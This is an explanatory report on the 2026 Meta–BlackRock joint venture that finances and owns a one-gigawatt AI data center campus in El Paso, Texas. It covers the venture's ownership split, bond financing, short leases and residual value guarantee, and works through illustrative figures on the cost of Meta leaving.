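# The Meta–BlackRock joint venture for a one-gigawatt AI data center in El Paso, Texas

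## The campus, the companies and the basics of project finance

On 28 July 2026 Meta, the company that runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, announced a joint venture to develop and own a data center campus in El Paso, Texas. A data center is a building that houses computer servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Meta is designing this one for artificial intelligence (AI). Under the terms Meta (2026) published that day, funds that BlackRock manages own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The two sides split about $14 billion of development costs in the same proportions. Meta began building the campus in October 2025, and it will continue to manage construction and rent the whole site from the venture. The partners expect to start bringing the campus's one gigawatt of capacity online in 2028.

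The joint venture is called Project Sopaipilla Holdings. BlackRock's funds hold their 80% stake through a separate company, Sopaipilla Investor. That company, not Meta, borrowed $12.5 billion from bond investors to help pay for the stake.

### The site

The campus lies in far Northeast El Paso, close to the New Mexico line, north of Stan Roberts Sr. Avenue and west of US Highway 54. Meta bought the 1,039 acres from the city in late 2023 for $8.5 million, or about $8,200 an acre, according to *Meta El Paso (McCloud)*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects. The City of El Paso's *Data Centers* page explains that El Paso Water, the city's utility, used to manage the land and that the city had set it aside for industry before it began talking to Meta. Local records list the project under Wurldwide LLC, a Meta subsidiary, and describe up to five construction phases.

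The first phase has 1.2 million square feet of buildings. Cleanview reports that Meta filed plans in April 2026 for 12 more buildings, totaling 25.9 million square feet, and six substations of its own. That area looks too large to be floor space alone and may include land around the buildings. It equals about 595 acres, more than half the site, while Fortune (2026) put Hyperion, Meta's much more powerful campus in Louisiana, at 4 million square feet.

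Meta wants to use the campus to train AI models and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. Because it does not know what hardware it will want in a few years, Meta designed the buildings to hold both ordinary servers and future generations of AI equipment.

### What one gigawatt means

Data center companies measure size in electrical power, since power limits how many chips a site can run. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is a rate of energy use. A campus that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. Mendoza-Moyers (2025), in *Meta to build $1.5 billion data center in Northeast El Paso*, described an earlier and much smaller plan that needed a little over 100 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. The present plan is up to ten times as large, roughly enough for several hundred thousand homes. Unlike homes, which use most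 of their power at certain hours, a data center draws close to its maximum day and night.

Published capacity figures for El Paso differ slightly. On 24 July 2026, the infrastructure finance trade publication Proximo gave 960 megawatts in *BlackRock, Meta prep $12.3bn Texas DC project bond* (2026). Four days later, it gave "up to 1GW" in *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026). Meta consistently uses one gigawatt.

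Rounding is the most likely reason the two El Paso figures differ. Credit analysts tend to use exact figures, while companies prefer round ones. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025), for instance, puts Meta's Louisiana campus at 2.064 gigawatts. It is possible, but less likely, that one El Paso figure measures the site's power supply and the other the power that reaches its servers. The supply figure should then be the larger one, because cooling uses some of the power, but Meta calls its gigawatt, the larger figure, "compute capacity".

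### From $800 million to $14 billion

The project was far smaller when it began. In December 2023 the city and county approved steps to support an estimated $800 million investment in a data center, according to the City of El Paso's *Meta Takes Major Steps Toward Building Hyperscale Data Center in El Paso* (2023). ("Hyperscale" is the industry's word for very large data centers like those run by Meta and Microsoft.) Early plans spread construction over 25 years, according to Construction Reporter's *As Giant El Paso Data Center Project Moves Forward*.

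Meta broke ground in October 2025 and gave a figure of $1.5 billion. Brad Davis, Meta's director of community and economic development for data centers, told Mendoza-Moyers that AI was driving much of the growth. Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) says the site "can scale to 1GW". The company corrected the post the same day to clarify that the $1.5 billion, the 100 permanent jobs and the 1,800 construction jobs applied only to an initial phase.

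On 26 March 2026 Meta committed to the full gigawatt. It raised the investment to more than $10 billion, the number of permanent jobs to more than 300 and the peak construction workforce to more than 4,000. Bloomberg's *Meta Increases Investment in El Paso Data Center to $10 Billion* (2026) gave 2028 as the year the campus would come online. Part of the increase from $1.5 billion came from counting the whole campus instead of one phase, but Meta also planned to do within a few years work that the early plans had spread over decades. In July Meta said it expected to *begin* bringing capacity online in 2028, whereas Cleanview lists the full gigawatt for that year.

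By May 2026 Meta had hired Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase to arrange about $13 billion for the campus, most of it debt, according to JBizNews' *Meta Enlists Wall Street Giants to Finance Its $13 Billion Texas AI* (2026), a secondhand account of earlier reporting. Bond investors heard the terms in July, and the venture was announced on July 28 with a figure of about $14 billion.

Meta's July announcement gave both $10 billion as its own "investment" and $14 billion as the venture's total development costs, which cover the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The last step, from $10 billion to $14 billion, therefore does not show a cost overrun. Before the bond sale, BTW Media had warned that the published dollar figures covered different things and that nobody had reconciled them.

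In satellite images from 6 May 2026, Cleanview saw foundations for three data center buildings, walls or frames going up on two of them, and the start of a roof on one. Meta (2026) told the El Paso City Council in a letter on 9 June that over 2,300 people were working on site, and it gave the same number in late July. The power supply is less settled. In September, administrative judges recommended that Texas regulators approve a gas plant beside the campus on the condition that other electricity customers do not pay for it (Pskowski, 2026, *Texas Electric Utility Only Considered Gas to Power $10 Billion Meta Data Center*).

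### Meta, Meta Compute and BlackRock

El Paso is Meta's 29th data center by the company's count, its third in Texas, and part of a much larger program. In January 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set up Meta Compute, an initiative to build "tens of gigawatts" of AI infrastructure this decade, according to Axios' *Meta launches new "Meta Compute" initiative to build AI infrastructure* (2026). He spoke of hundreds of gigawatts over the longer term. Santosh Janardhan, the head of global engineering, leads the initiative, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg announces new 'Meta Compute' initiative for its data center*. Daniel Gross, a recent hire who had run the AI company Safe Superintelligence, leads a group that plans Meta's long-term computing needs, where to build, and how to secure chips and energy. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's new president and vice chair, looks for partners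 to help finance the initiative. The El Paso venture is a financing partnership of this kind, but with a private investor, whereas Fortune described her brief as working with governments.

BlackRock invests other people's money, much of it for pension funds and insurers. Funds run by two of its units hold the 80% stake, according to BTW Media, which cites a Bloomberg report. One unit, Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), which BlackRock bought in 2024, invests in assets such as airports, pipelines and power plants. The other, HPS Investment Partners, which it bought in 2025, specializes in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make in place of banks. The investors in the GIP and HPS funds therefore stand to gain or lose more from the campus than BlackRock's own shareholders do.

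BlackRock already had other ties to Meta's building program. Quartz (2026) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds that financed Hyperion. The firm also acquired Aligned Data Centers in a $40 billion deal, and Aligned is backing a site in Shippingport, Pennsylvania, that Meta has agreed to rent.

### Why Meta would let others own its data center

Meta could probably have paid for El Paso itself. When it decided to expand Hyperion to five gigawatts, at a cost of more than $50 billion, it kept ownership of the expansion, according to Quartz. In El Paso, Meta chose outside ownership, which adds to its costs because the rent has to cover the interest on the bonds and a profit for BlackRock's funds.

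The scale of Meta's spending explains part of the choice. Reuters' *Meta, BlackRock partner on US$14 billion El Paso data centre* (2026) reports that Meta plans to spend $600 billion on data centers by 2028 and that its shares had fallen about 10% during the year as investors questioned the cost of AI. If a partner pays for 80% of a $14 billion campus, Meta has about $11 billion more to spend on other things, such as chips. Meta gives a similar explanation, citing speed, flexibility and a wider range of funding sources.

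Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* that the arrangement keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet, the statement of what a company owns and owes. The $12.5 billion bond is the debt of Sopaipilla Investor, so it does not appear among Meta's borrowings. Meta still has obligations connected with the campus, including its rent.

Leasing also lets Meta move out when a lease ends, instead of being stuck with the buildings as an owner would be. This matters because nobody knows how much computing power Meta will want in the 2030s, or whether buildings from 2028 will suit the chips of that time. Meta's leases run for only four years at first, with options to extend them to 20. How much the right to leave is worth depends on what Meta must pay when it does, because it has also guaranteed part of the campus's value.

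### How a company borrows against a tenant's rent

The financing uses a special-purpose vehicle, a company that investors create for a single project to keep its debts separate from their own.

Suppose a grocery chain needs a warehouse that costs $10 million. Investors set up a company, Warehouse Co., whose only business is to own the building. They put in $2 million, and Warehouse Co. borrows the other $8 million at 6% interest. The chain signs a 15-year triple-net lease at $1 million a year, which means it also pays the taxes, insurance and maintenance. This leaves all the rent for the lenders and owners.

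Warehouse Co. needs about $824,000 a year to repay the loan in equal yearly installments over 15 years. Each installment covers the interest due and some of the principal, so the debt is called *amortizing*. The remaining $176,000 goes to the investors, a yearly return of almost 9% on their $2 million. After 15 years, they own the warehouse free of debt. If the chain stops paying, the lenders can take the warehouse but have no claim on anything else the investors own, so they study the tenant more closely than the landlord.

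If the chain instead signs for only four years and then leaves, Warehouse Co. still owes about $6.5 million and has no rent coming in. If the empty building sells for $5 million, the lenders lose $1.5 million. Few would lend on those terms unless someone promised to cover the gap. The chain could guarantee that the building will be worth at least $6.5 million when it moves out. This promise is called a residual value guarantee, and Meta has given one in El Paso.

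The real structure has one more layer than Warehouse Co., which both owns the building and owes the debt. In El Paso, the joint venture owns the campus and collects Meta's rent, but the borrower is Sopaipilla Investor, which owns 80% of the joint venture. Bondholders therefore depend on Meta paying the venture and the venture passing money on to Sopaipilla Investor.

Two measures describe how safe lenders think such a debt is. A credit rating is a rating agency's opinion, on a scale that begins at AAA, of how likely a borrower is to pay in full and on time. Debt rated BBB- or higher is investment grade, and many insurers and pension funds hold little else. The spread is the extra yield that a bond pays over US Treasury debt. If Treasuries yield 4.5% and Warehouse Co. pays 6%, its spread is 1.5 percentage points. A small change in the spread greatly affects how much the investors keep. At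 8% interest, the yearly installment would rise to about $935,000, leaving them $65,000 instead of $176,000.

Fitch expected to rate Sopaipilla Investor's notes AA- and S&P a preliminary A+, according to The DESK's *Meta taps BlackRock for latest giant data centre*. Both ratings are comfortably investment grade, although the company's only business is its stake in an unfinished campus. KBRA (2026), another rating agency, gave a lower rating of BBB to a similar-sized financing, $14 billion of notes from a special-purpose company that is building a 974-megawatt campus in Michigan. The comparison is rough because agencies use different methods, but the Michigan tenant is Oracle, whose credit is weaker than Meta's.

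## What Meta and BlackRock each put into the venture

Project Sopaipilla Holdings gets its first assets and cash at financial close, the day the agreements take effect. According to Meta's July announcement, Meta contributes the land and the unfinished construction, which the parties value at about $2.3 billion, and BlackRock's funds contribute about $4.9 billion in cash. Meta then receives about $1 billion back.

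The $1 billion payment to Meta brings its share of the contributions close to its 20% ownership stake. With only the first two transfers, Meta would have supplied $2.3 billion of the $7.2 billion total, or 32%. The payment reduces Meta's contribution to $1.3 billion and the total to $6.2 billion, so Meta supplies 21% and BlackRock's funds supply 79%. Rounding explains the one-point difference from 20%. If the other two figures are exact, a payment of $1.075 billion would produce a split of 20% and 80%.

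Meta puts in no cash, and the announcement mentions no borrowing by the venture, so the $1 billion paid to Meta presumably comes out of BlackRock's $4.9 billion. In effect, the funds buy most of an unfinished campus and pay in advance for some of the remaining work. They owe Meta $1.84 billion for an 80% share of the existing site. The venture keeps $3.9 billion for construction, and Meta owes 20% of that, or $0.78 billion. That leaves about $1.06 billion for Meta.

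The two sides could have reached an 80/20 ownership split without any payment to Meta, but BlackRock's funds would have had to contribute $9.2 billion, four times the value of Meta's site. The venture would probably have held much of that money long before it was needed for construction.

Meta paid the city $8.5 million for the land, so unless the parties marked the land up steeply, nearly all of the $2.3 billion is construction. That is already more than the $1.5 billion figure Meta gave for the first phase when it broke ground nine months earlier. Meta did not say whether the $2.3 billion is the amount it had spent or an appraisal of the work. If the valuation is above cost, Meta made a profit on the share it sold.

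### Has the deal closed?

On 28 July Meta said it expected the transaction to close "in the coming days". Three law firms publicized their work on it by the end of the month, but none reported that it had closed. *Kirkland Advises BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners and HPS Investment Partners* (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026) still described the contributions in the future tense. Latham & Watkins (2026), Meta's counsel, wrote on 30 July only that the companies had announced a venture. On 31 July Milbank (2026), which advised Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan, described the bond sale and gave its size as $12.6 billion instead of $12.5 billion.

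The venture probably closed in early August, though this is an inference, because neither the companies nor their lawyers gave a closing date in these announcements. The debt was in place, and Meta had forecast a closing within days. Latham had lawyers working on antitrust and energy regulation, where approvals can delay a deal, but Meta is unlikely to have made that forecast if it was still waiting for an approval. Proximo reported in a 28 July headline that BlackRock had closed the bond, but that was the funds' borrowing, which is separate from closing the venture.

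### Paying the rest of the $14 billion

The 80/20 split of development costs makes BlackRock's funds responsible for about $11.2 billion of the $14 billion and Meta for about $2.8 billion. If the $14 billion includes the work Meta had already done, as the word "total" suggests, the contributions add up like this:

| Billions of dollars | Meta | BlackRock's funds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution at closing | 2.3 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
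| Payment back to Meta | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Net contribution at closing | 1.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| Still to pay | 1.5 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| Total | 2.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 |

On this reading, Meta as an owner has to pay only about $500 million more in cash to finish the campus, before any rent, because it gets $1 billion at closing and owes $1.5 billion during construction. If it had kept the whole site, it would have had to fund the remaining $11.7 billion itself.

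The $14 billion may instead count only spending after the closing, in which case the funds would contribute about $13 billion in all. The size of the bond is some evidence for this. Meta said the bond would pay for "a portion" of BlackRock's investment, but the bond is $12.5 billion, and 80% of $14 billion is only $11.2 billion. However, borrowers often raise extra money to cover interest until the rent starts, which would explain the difference just as well.

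Meta and BlackRock did not announce a schedule for the later payments or a penalty for missing one. They also did not say who pays if the campus, which will not start operating until 2028, costs more than $14 billion. If they split an overrun 80/20, going 10% over budget would cost the funds $1.12 billion and Meta $280 million. The funds might have to find new money for their share, because Sopaipilla Investor has borrowed a fixed amount. But the contracts may make Meta absorb some or all of an overrun, since Meta manages the construction.

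### Buildings without servers

The $14 billion covers only the buildings and the equipment that Meta calls "long-lived". The power equipment it covers probably includes the substations Meta has planned for the site, but not the gas plant that El Paso Electric proposed to build next door.

Meta did not list servers or chips or expressly exclude them, but they almost certainly fall outside the $14 billion. Companies replace AI chips after several years, so "long-lived" would be an odd description of them. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the day after the announcement, chief financial officer Susan Li also treated servers as a separate decision. She said that for 2028 and beyond, Meta was "laying down data center and network foundations to accommodate future server decisions".

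The venture is therefore paying for a campus that cannot run an AI model until someone, presumably Meta, installs the hardware. Meta has not given a price for the El Paso hardware. BlackRock's funds would not own the chips, so they would not lose money directly when the chips became outdated, but they would still own buildings that might not suit the next generation of chips.

The missing servers also make it harder to interpret Meta's other figure, an investment of "over $10 billion from Meta". Meta's share of the venture is only $2.8 billion, so the figure could also include more than $7 billion of servers. More likely, Meta reused its March figure, from before it had announced a partner, as it did with the job numbers. The $14 billion campus does cost "over $10 billion", but most of that money comes from BlackRock's funds and their lenders. Without a breakdown from Meta, the two figures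 cannot be reconciled.

### Builder, manager and tenant

Meta still largely runs the campus after selling 80% of it. It provides the venture with construction management, administrative services and property management, and it will be the "initial sole occupant", which allows for other tenants if Meta moves out. The Next Web's *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture* describes Meta as leasing the campus back, a common arrangement in which a company sells a building and stays on as its tenant.

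This gives Meta conflicting interests. As construction manager, it supervises the contractors and tracks the budget and schedule for buildings that it will occupy but that others are largely paying for. It could favor more expensive cooling equipment, for example, because the funds would pay four-fifths of the cost. That incentive is weakened because Meta will pay rent on the whole campus and has guaranteed part of its value. BlackRock also hired its own technical advisers, including Turner & Townsend, a construction cost consultancy. Arup, an engineering firm, provided independent engineering services to Meta.

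The companies have not said who sits on the venture's board, which decisions need Meta's consent, how much Meta earns for its services, or whether BlackRock can replace Meta as manager. An 80% owner would normally have control, but partners can agree to a different arrangement. Who controls the venture also affects how it appears in Meta's accounts, because accountants look at who makes the important decisions as well as who owns the larger stake.

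### The plan in spring 2026

Reports from the spring described a different arrangement. Blockport's *Meta Secures $13B Financing for El Paso Data Center* reported that the $13 billion package Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan were arranging combined debt with a smaller amount of equity. Catenaa called the El Paso deal "mostly straight debt" and contrasted it with Hyperion, where funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80%. Catenaa said Meta would own more of the El Paso campus directly, which would give it more long-term control but also put more of the project on its balance sheet.

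By 22 July, when Stanciuc reported on the debt sale, BlackRock was due to own 80% of the venture. The final terms closely follow those Meta announced for the Hyperion deal, which included the same ownership split, the same commitment to proportional funding, and the same construction and property management roles for Meta.

The venture involves about as much money as the spring plan, and debt still pays for most of the campus. The main differences are that Sopaipilla Investor owes the debt and BlackRock's funds own most of the property. Meta may have changed its mind between May and July. Or it may have been looking for a partner all along, and Catenaa, a secondary source, read too much into early reports of a mostly debt-funded deal. Meta said it chose BlackRock after a "highly competitive process". Holding a competition for 80% of a $14 billion campus and then negotiating the contracts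 would normally take months, so the search had probably begun by the time those reports appeared.

### Meta's reasons for taking a partner

Zuckerberg said the partnership allows Meta "to move faster and at greater scale". The El Paso project itself shows little sign of moving faster, because Meta was already aiming for 2028 before it announced a partner. Any speedup from BlackRock's money is more likely to be in Meta's other projects, because Meta can spend less of its own cash on El Paso.

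Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was only $784 million in the second quarter of 2026. Li reported capital spending of $31.1 billion for that quarter. Meta still had $90.3 billion in cash and securities, against $83.7 billion of debt, so it could have paid for El Paso from savings or by borrowing more. But it expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects over the full year. Li presented the BlackRock venture as a supplement to operating cash flow and ordinary debt. She also said Meta wanted long-term financing for AI infrastructure because the projects have long time horizons.

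Li put more weight on flexibility later that day, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026). Ron Josey, an analyst at Citigroup, asked how Meta chooses between working with a partner and building alone. Li answered that Meta uses partnerships "to gain more flexibility for our compute plans". She said Meta was short of computing power and was confident it could use what it was building for 2026 and 2027. It was less sure about 2028 and beyond, when the El Paso data center opens.

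That uncertainty does not fully explain how Meta chooses, because the company kept ownership of the much larger Hyperion expansion despite it.

Youssef Squali, an analyst at Truist Securities, then asked how investors should view the off-balance-sheet obligations from these ventures. Li replied that Meta can review its computing needs every four years and that the value of its guarantee, which she called a "backstop", falls over time. She gave no figures and referred him to Meta's quarterly report. The decline helps Meta much less if it leaves after the first four years, when the guarantee is still close to its largest, than if it stays for many years.

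## Meta's leases and its guarantee of the campus's value

Meta will rent the whole campus from Project Sopaipilla Holdings under several leases. The leases have a four-year initial term and four options to extend, for up to 20 years in all, according to Meta's July announcement. Meta did not give the length of each extension, but if they are equal, each would be four years.

Nor did Meta give a start date. The bond offers a clue, because Proximo reported that the notes mature in November 2048, 20 years after the year in which Meta expects the first capacity. The dates for Hyperion line up in the same way. Its leases start in 2029 and its bond matures in May 2049, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unofficial set of notes on that deal. If all the El Paso leases begin in late 2028 and Meta keeps extending them, its choices fall on these dates:

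| Approximate date | Years into the lease | What Meta can do | Guarantee of the campus's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2028 | 0 | Move in and start paying rent | Starts, with a threshold of about $13 billion |
| Late 2032 | 4 | Leave, or extend to 2036 | In force, lower threshold |
| Late 2036 | 8 | Leave, or extend to 2040 | In force, lower again |
| Late 2040 | 12 | Leave, or extend to 2044 | In force, lower again |
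| Late 2044 | 16 | Leave, or extend to 2048 | Ends |
| November 2048 | 20 | Leases run out | None; the bond matures |

The dates may vary by building. MTS reports that Hyperion has eleven leases, one per building, and Meta's El Paso announcement also refers to leases and guarantees in the plural. Separate leases would let Meta give up some buildings and keep others. Meta presumably has to give notice well before a lease ends, so it may have to make its first decision in 2031.

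Meta's lease could run as long as the bond, but Meta has committed to paying rent only until 2032, and bondholders will still be owed principal 16 years after that. Gambale and Barbuscia (2026) wrote in *BlackRock Kicks Off $12.3 Billion Bond Sale for Meta Data Center* that Meta's lease commitments back the debt. Those commitments are only part of the backing, because four years of rent cannot repay $12.5 billion.

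### Why lenders discount a tenant's options

An option to extend a lease binds only the landlord, so the venture must let Meta stay in 2032 if it wants to but cannot require it to. Cautious lenders therefore ask how much debt the rent could repay if the tenant never extended the lease.

Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Hyperion and Michigan financings, writes in *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) that rating agencies give "little or no value" to renewals at the tenant's discretion. It describes a common arrangement in which the tenant signs a 15-year lease and the lenders size the debt to that term. Data center leases normally had initial terms of 10 to 15 years, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Some recent leases have initial terms of only four years, because tenants fear that chips will quickly become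 obsolete and doubt whether AI will be profitable.

A landlord can borrow much more against a long lease than a short one. Suppose the El Paso bond pays 7% interest, slightly less than the yield investors were seeking according to Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026). Suppose also that Sopaipilla Investor repays the $12.5 billion in equal yearly installments over the 20 years from late 2028. Each installment would be about $1.18 billion. Fifteen years of these payments would support a loan of only $10.7 billion, and four years about $4 billion. On these assumptions, about $8.5 billion of the bond depends on something other than the four years of rent Meta has promised.

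Rating agencies do give lease renewals some weight. KBRA assigned a preliminary A+ rating to as much as $3.6 billion of debt from QTS, a data center company, and counted a "strong case for lease renewals" in the debt's favor. But KBRA also tested the deal with lower rents on renewal at some sites, and it considered the rating constrained by the large balance that QTS would have to refinance at each maturity.

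The law firm also calls termination for convenience (a tenant's right to end a lease early without giving a reason) a "non-starter". It advises landlords to pair any termination right with a fee large enough to cover the outstanding debt. Meta's right to leave every four years exposes lenders to much the same loss, though it is not technically a termination right.

Clifford Chance nevertheless puts Hyperion in its strongest group of financings, those whose bond ratings track the tenant's own credit. It defines these as financings with leases that run to the bond's maturity and either a residual value guarantee or a full guarantee of the rent. Hyperion's leases run that long only if Meta uses every option, so its place in the group must depend mainly on the residual value guarantee. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that Meta's guarantee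 set off a bidding war among lenders to finance the campus.

### How the guarantee works

Meta's El Paso guarantees have a combined threshold of about $13 billion, which falls over time. If certain conditions arise during the first 16 years of the lease term, Meta has to pay at most the amount by which a property's fair value at that time is below its threshold. Fair value is roughly what a willing buyer would pay.

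Meta's announcement did not list the conditions for a payment under the guarantee. For Hyperion, MTS quotes Meta as saying that a payment could follow "a non-renewal or termination of a lease". Meta presented that guarantee as a way to "balance this optionality", meaning that it gave the guarantee in exchange for short leases. The El Paso terms follow Hyperion's so closely in other respects that Meta's departure is almost certainly the main trigger there too. If so, a fall in the campus's value would cost Meta nothing under the guarantee as long as it kept renewing its leases.

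Meta's departure alone may not trigger a payment, since its Hyperion wording also requires "certain conditions" to be met afterward. The venture might first have to look for a buyer or a new tenant. MTS describes a sale of the Hyperion campus, with Meta covering any shortfall if the price is below the guaranteed value. The El Paso announcement refers instead to fair value, which an appraiser can estimate without a sale. That could lead to disputes, because few, if any, empty gigawatt campuses have been sold, so appraisers would have little to compare with. If Meta's appraisal and BlackRock's differed by $1 billion, their estimates of what Meta owed would differ by the same amount.

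Once the campus is running, lenders should have either the guarantee or a signed lease for every year of the bond, despite the guarantee's 16-year limit. Meta makes its last decision on whether to stay after year 16. If it leaves then, the guarantee should still apply, assuming the contracts count a departure on the final day. If it stays, it commits to rent until 2048, when the bond matures. During construction, lenders have neither a tenant in place nor, apparently, this guarantee. S&P, as quoted by The DESK, still sees a "substantial level of risk transfer to Meta" in that phase, so Meta has probably made other commitments that cover it.

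The July announcement gave no schedule for the threshold's decline. MTS cites Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan as saying that Hyperion's threshold always stays above the outstanding debt. This is secondhand, but El Paso's opening figures fit the same design, with a $13 billion threshold and a $12.5 billion bond. In the example with 7% interest, Sopaipilla Investor would still owe $11.1 billion after year 4, $9.4 billion after year 8, $7.0 billion after year 12 and $4.0 billion after year 16. A threshold that stayed 4% above the debt, as it is at the start, would be $11.6 billion, $9.7 billion, $7.3 billion and $4.2 billion on those dates. Debt repaid in equal installments falls slowly at first because most of each early payment is interest, so a threshold that follows the debt would also fall slowly at first.

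### Two invented examples

Both examples use these estimated thresholds, and the campus values are made up.

Suppose Meta leaves after year 4, in late 2032, when companies have built too many data centers and the empty campus is worth $5 billion. The threshold is $11.6 billion, so Meta pays the venture the $6.6 billion difference. The campus and the cash are together worth $11.6 billion, slightly more than the $11.1 billion that Sopaipilla Investor owes its bondholders.

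*Meta leaves after year 12.* In late 2040, another technology company is willing to pay $9 billion for the campus. The threshold has fallen to $7.3 billion, so Meta pays nothing. If the venture sells and divides the money according to ownership, BlackRock's side receives $7.2 billion, enough to repay the remaining $7.0 billion of debt. Meta receives $1.8 billion for its 20%.

Sopaipilla Investor owes all of the debt but owns only 80% of the venture. In the first example, an 80% share of the $11.6 billion would be about $9.3 billion, leaving bondholders almost $2 billion short. For the guarantee to protect them fully in an early exit, the venture would have to pay Sopaipilla Investor before it paid Meta, or Meta would have to give up part of its share. Meta and BlackRock have not published the rules for dividing the money. S&P considers Sopaipilla Investor's credit quality close to Meta's,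 which would be hard to justify if Meta could leave in 2032 and take a fifth of the proceeds while bondholders were not fully repaid.

Even with an ordinary 80/20 division, Meta would bear most of the loss in the first example, where the campus cost $14 billion and is now worth $5 billion. Of that $9 billion drop, Meta would pay $6.6 billion through the guarantee and lose about another $500 million on its ownership stake. Capacity wrote that in such deals the private partner carries "the debt and the residual value risk". In El Paso, that is right about the debt but misleading about the value, because BlackRock's funds take most of the loss only until the campus's value falls to the threshold. If Meta leaves, it takes the loss below the threshold.

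### What a triple-net lease leaves Meta to pay

The guarantee matters only if Meta leaves. While Meta stays, it has to pay rent and probably nearly all the costs of running the campus, as tenants do under a triple-net lease. Meta did not use that term in its July announcement, but its Hyperion leases are triple-net, according to MTS, so the El Paso leases probably are too.

KBRA (2026) described a smaller triple-net lease in Loudoun County, Virginia, under which a very large technology company rents an 80-megawatt data center for about $65 million a year and also pays the operating expenses. Under similar terms in El Paso, Meta would pay for property taxes, insurance premiums, security guards, repairs to cooling equipment and backup generators, electricity, and water. It would pay for its servers separately.

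It is less clear who pays for large replacements. A campus that runs for 20 years will need some new chillers, batteries and switchgear. A strict triple-net lease puts those costs on the tenant, while looser versions can leave the landlord responsible for the roof, the structure or worn-out equipment.

Lenders like these leases because they make the rent predictable. If insurance premiums double, Meta pays more and the venture's income stays the same. Clifford Chance explains that when the landlord pays such costs, agencies want cash set aside for maintenance and more rent for each dollar of debt, so the landlord can borrow less.

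Meta will also manage the property, so it will largely decide how much maintenance to do and then pay for it. The guarantee weakens the incentive a departing tenant has to skimp on maintenance in its last years. If the campus is already worth less than the threshold, every $100 million of value lost to neglect adds $100 million to what Meta owes under the guarantee. If the campus is worth more than the threshold, Meta bears only 20% of the loss, its share as an owner.

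Meta has not published the rent, but it can be roughly estimated from the debt. The venture would need to distribute about $1.5 billion a year for Sopaipilla Investor's 80% share to cover an installment of $1.18 billion. MTS estimated Hyperion's rent at 11% to 12% of its development cost, and the same percentages in El Paso give $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion.

### What leaving would cost

The short leases give Meta the legal right to leave, which is the flexibility Li cited on Meta's follow-up call. The cost of leaving depends on what the campus is worth at the time.

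Ordinary aging would cost Meta little. Suppose the campus loses value evenly, reaching zero after either 20 or 30 years. The table compares that with the estimated thresholds, in billions of dollars:

| Meta leaves after | Threshold | Value if the campus lasts 20 years | Value if it lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 4 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Year 8 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Year 12 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
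| Year 16 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 6.5 |

If the campus loses value smoothly over a 30-year life, Meta never owes anything under the guarantee, while a 20-year life means it always owes something, but at most $1.7 billion. Market prices do not fall this smoothly, and a crash would cost Meta much more, especially if it came early. After year 4, Meta would start to owe money once the campus had lost 17% of its $14 billion cost. After year 16, the loss would have to reach 70%.

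In a crash, the guarantee would also give Meta a reason to stay. Suppose the campus is worth $5 billion in both 2032 and 2036. Leaving in 2032 would cost Meta $6.6 billion. Staying four more years would cost about $6 billion in rent, but the lower threshold in 2036 would reduce the guarantee payment by $1.9 billion. Before running costs, staying would therefore cost about $4 billion net, or $1 billion a year for a campus that rents for $1.5 billion a year. Meta might reasonably keep a campus it would give up if leaving were free.

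A change in hardware is one of several things that could lower the campus's value. The publication Capacity puts the useful life of AI chips at three to five years, which it treats as a mismatch between long debt and short-lived assets. Over 20 years, the buildings may have to house four or more generations of chips. The bond does not pay for the chips, but if new ones need denser power connections or a different kind of liquid cooling, a buyer would deduct the cost of refitting the halls from the price. Meta's flexible design reduces this risk, but its engineers cannot know what a server rack will need in 2040.

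A glut of data centers would probably do more damage. IFR reports that five large technology companies planned to spend more than $650 billion in 2026 and that their lease commitments had doubled in a year to $969 billion. If demand falls short of those plans, other tenants would leave too, and their empty campuses could come on the market in the same years as the one in El Paso.

The site's size also limits the number of possible tenants, because few companies can use a gigawatt in one place. The venture could divide the campus among several tenants, but that would take time, and each would need electricity from a supply that El Paso Electric has planned around Meta. Rents elsewhere are another reason for caution. The Virginia data center that KBRA described brings in about $0.8 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a gigawatt would bring in roughly $800 million a year, a little over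 half the estimated rent in El Paso. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single lease and rents depend on when and where a tenant signed.

The guarantee depends on the price of empty buildings in 2032 or later. Demand for compute is strong for now. On Meta's results call, Zuckerberg said the company was getting "a lot of offers for compute at a significant premium", but those offers were for working servers in 2026. Li expected industry capacity to stay tight for the foreseeable future.

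Rating agencies disagree about how much weight to give the guarantee. In October 2025 S&P counted none of the Hyperion guarantee as Meta's debt, because an outside appraisal put the campus's value well above the guaranteed amount. Moody's warned in February 2026 that large numbers of leases reduce companies' flexibility, "particularly if there is a rapid change in industry conditions", according to IFR. S&P's reasoning holds only if the campus would keep most of its value without Meta. An appraisal that assumes a paying tenant would be a poor estimate of what the buildings would sell for empty.

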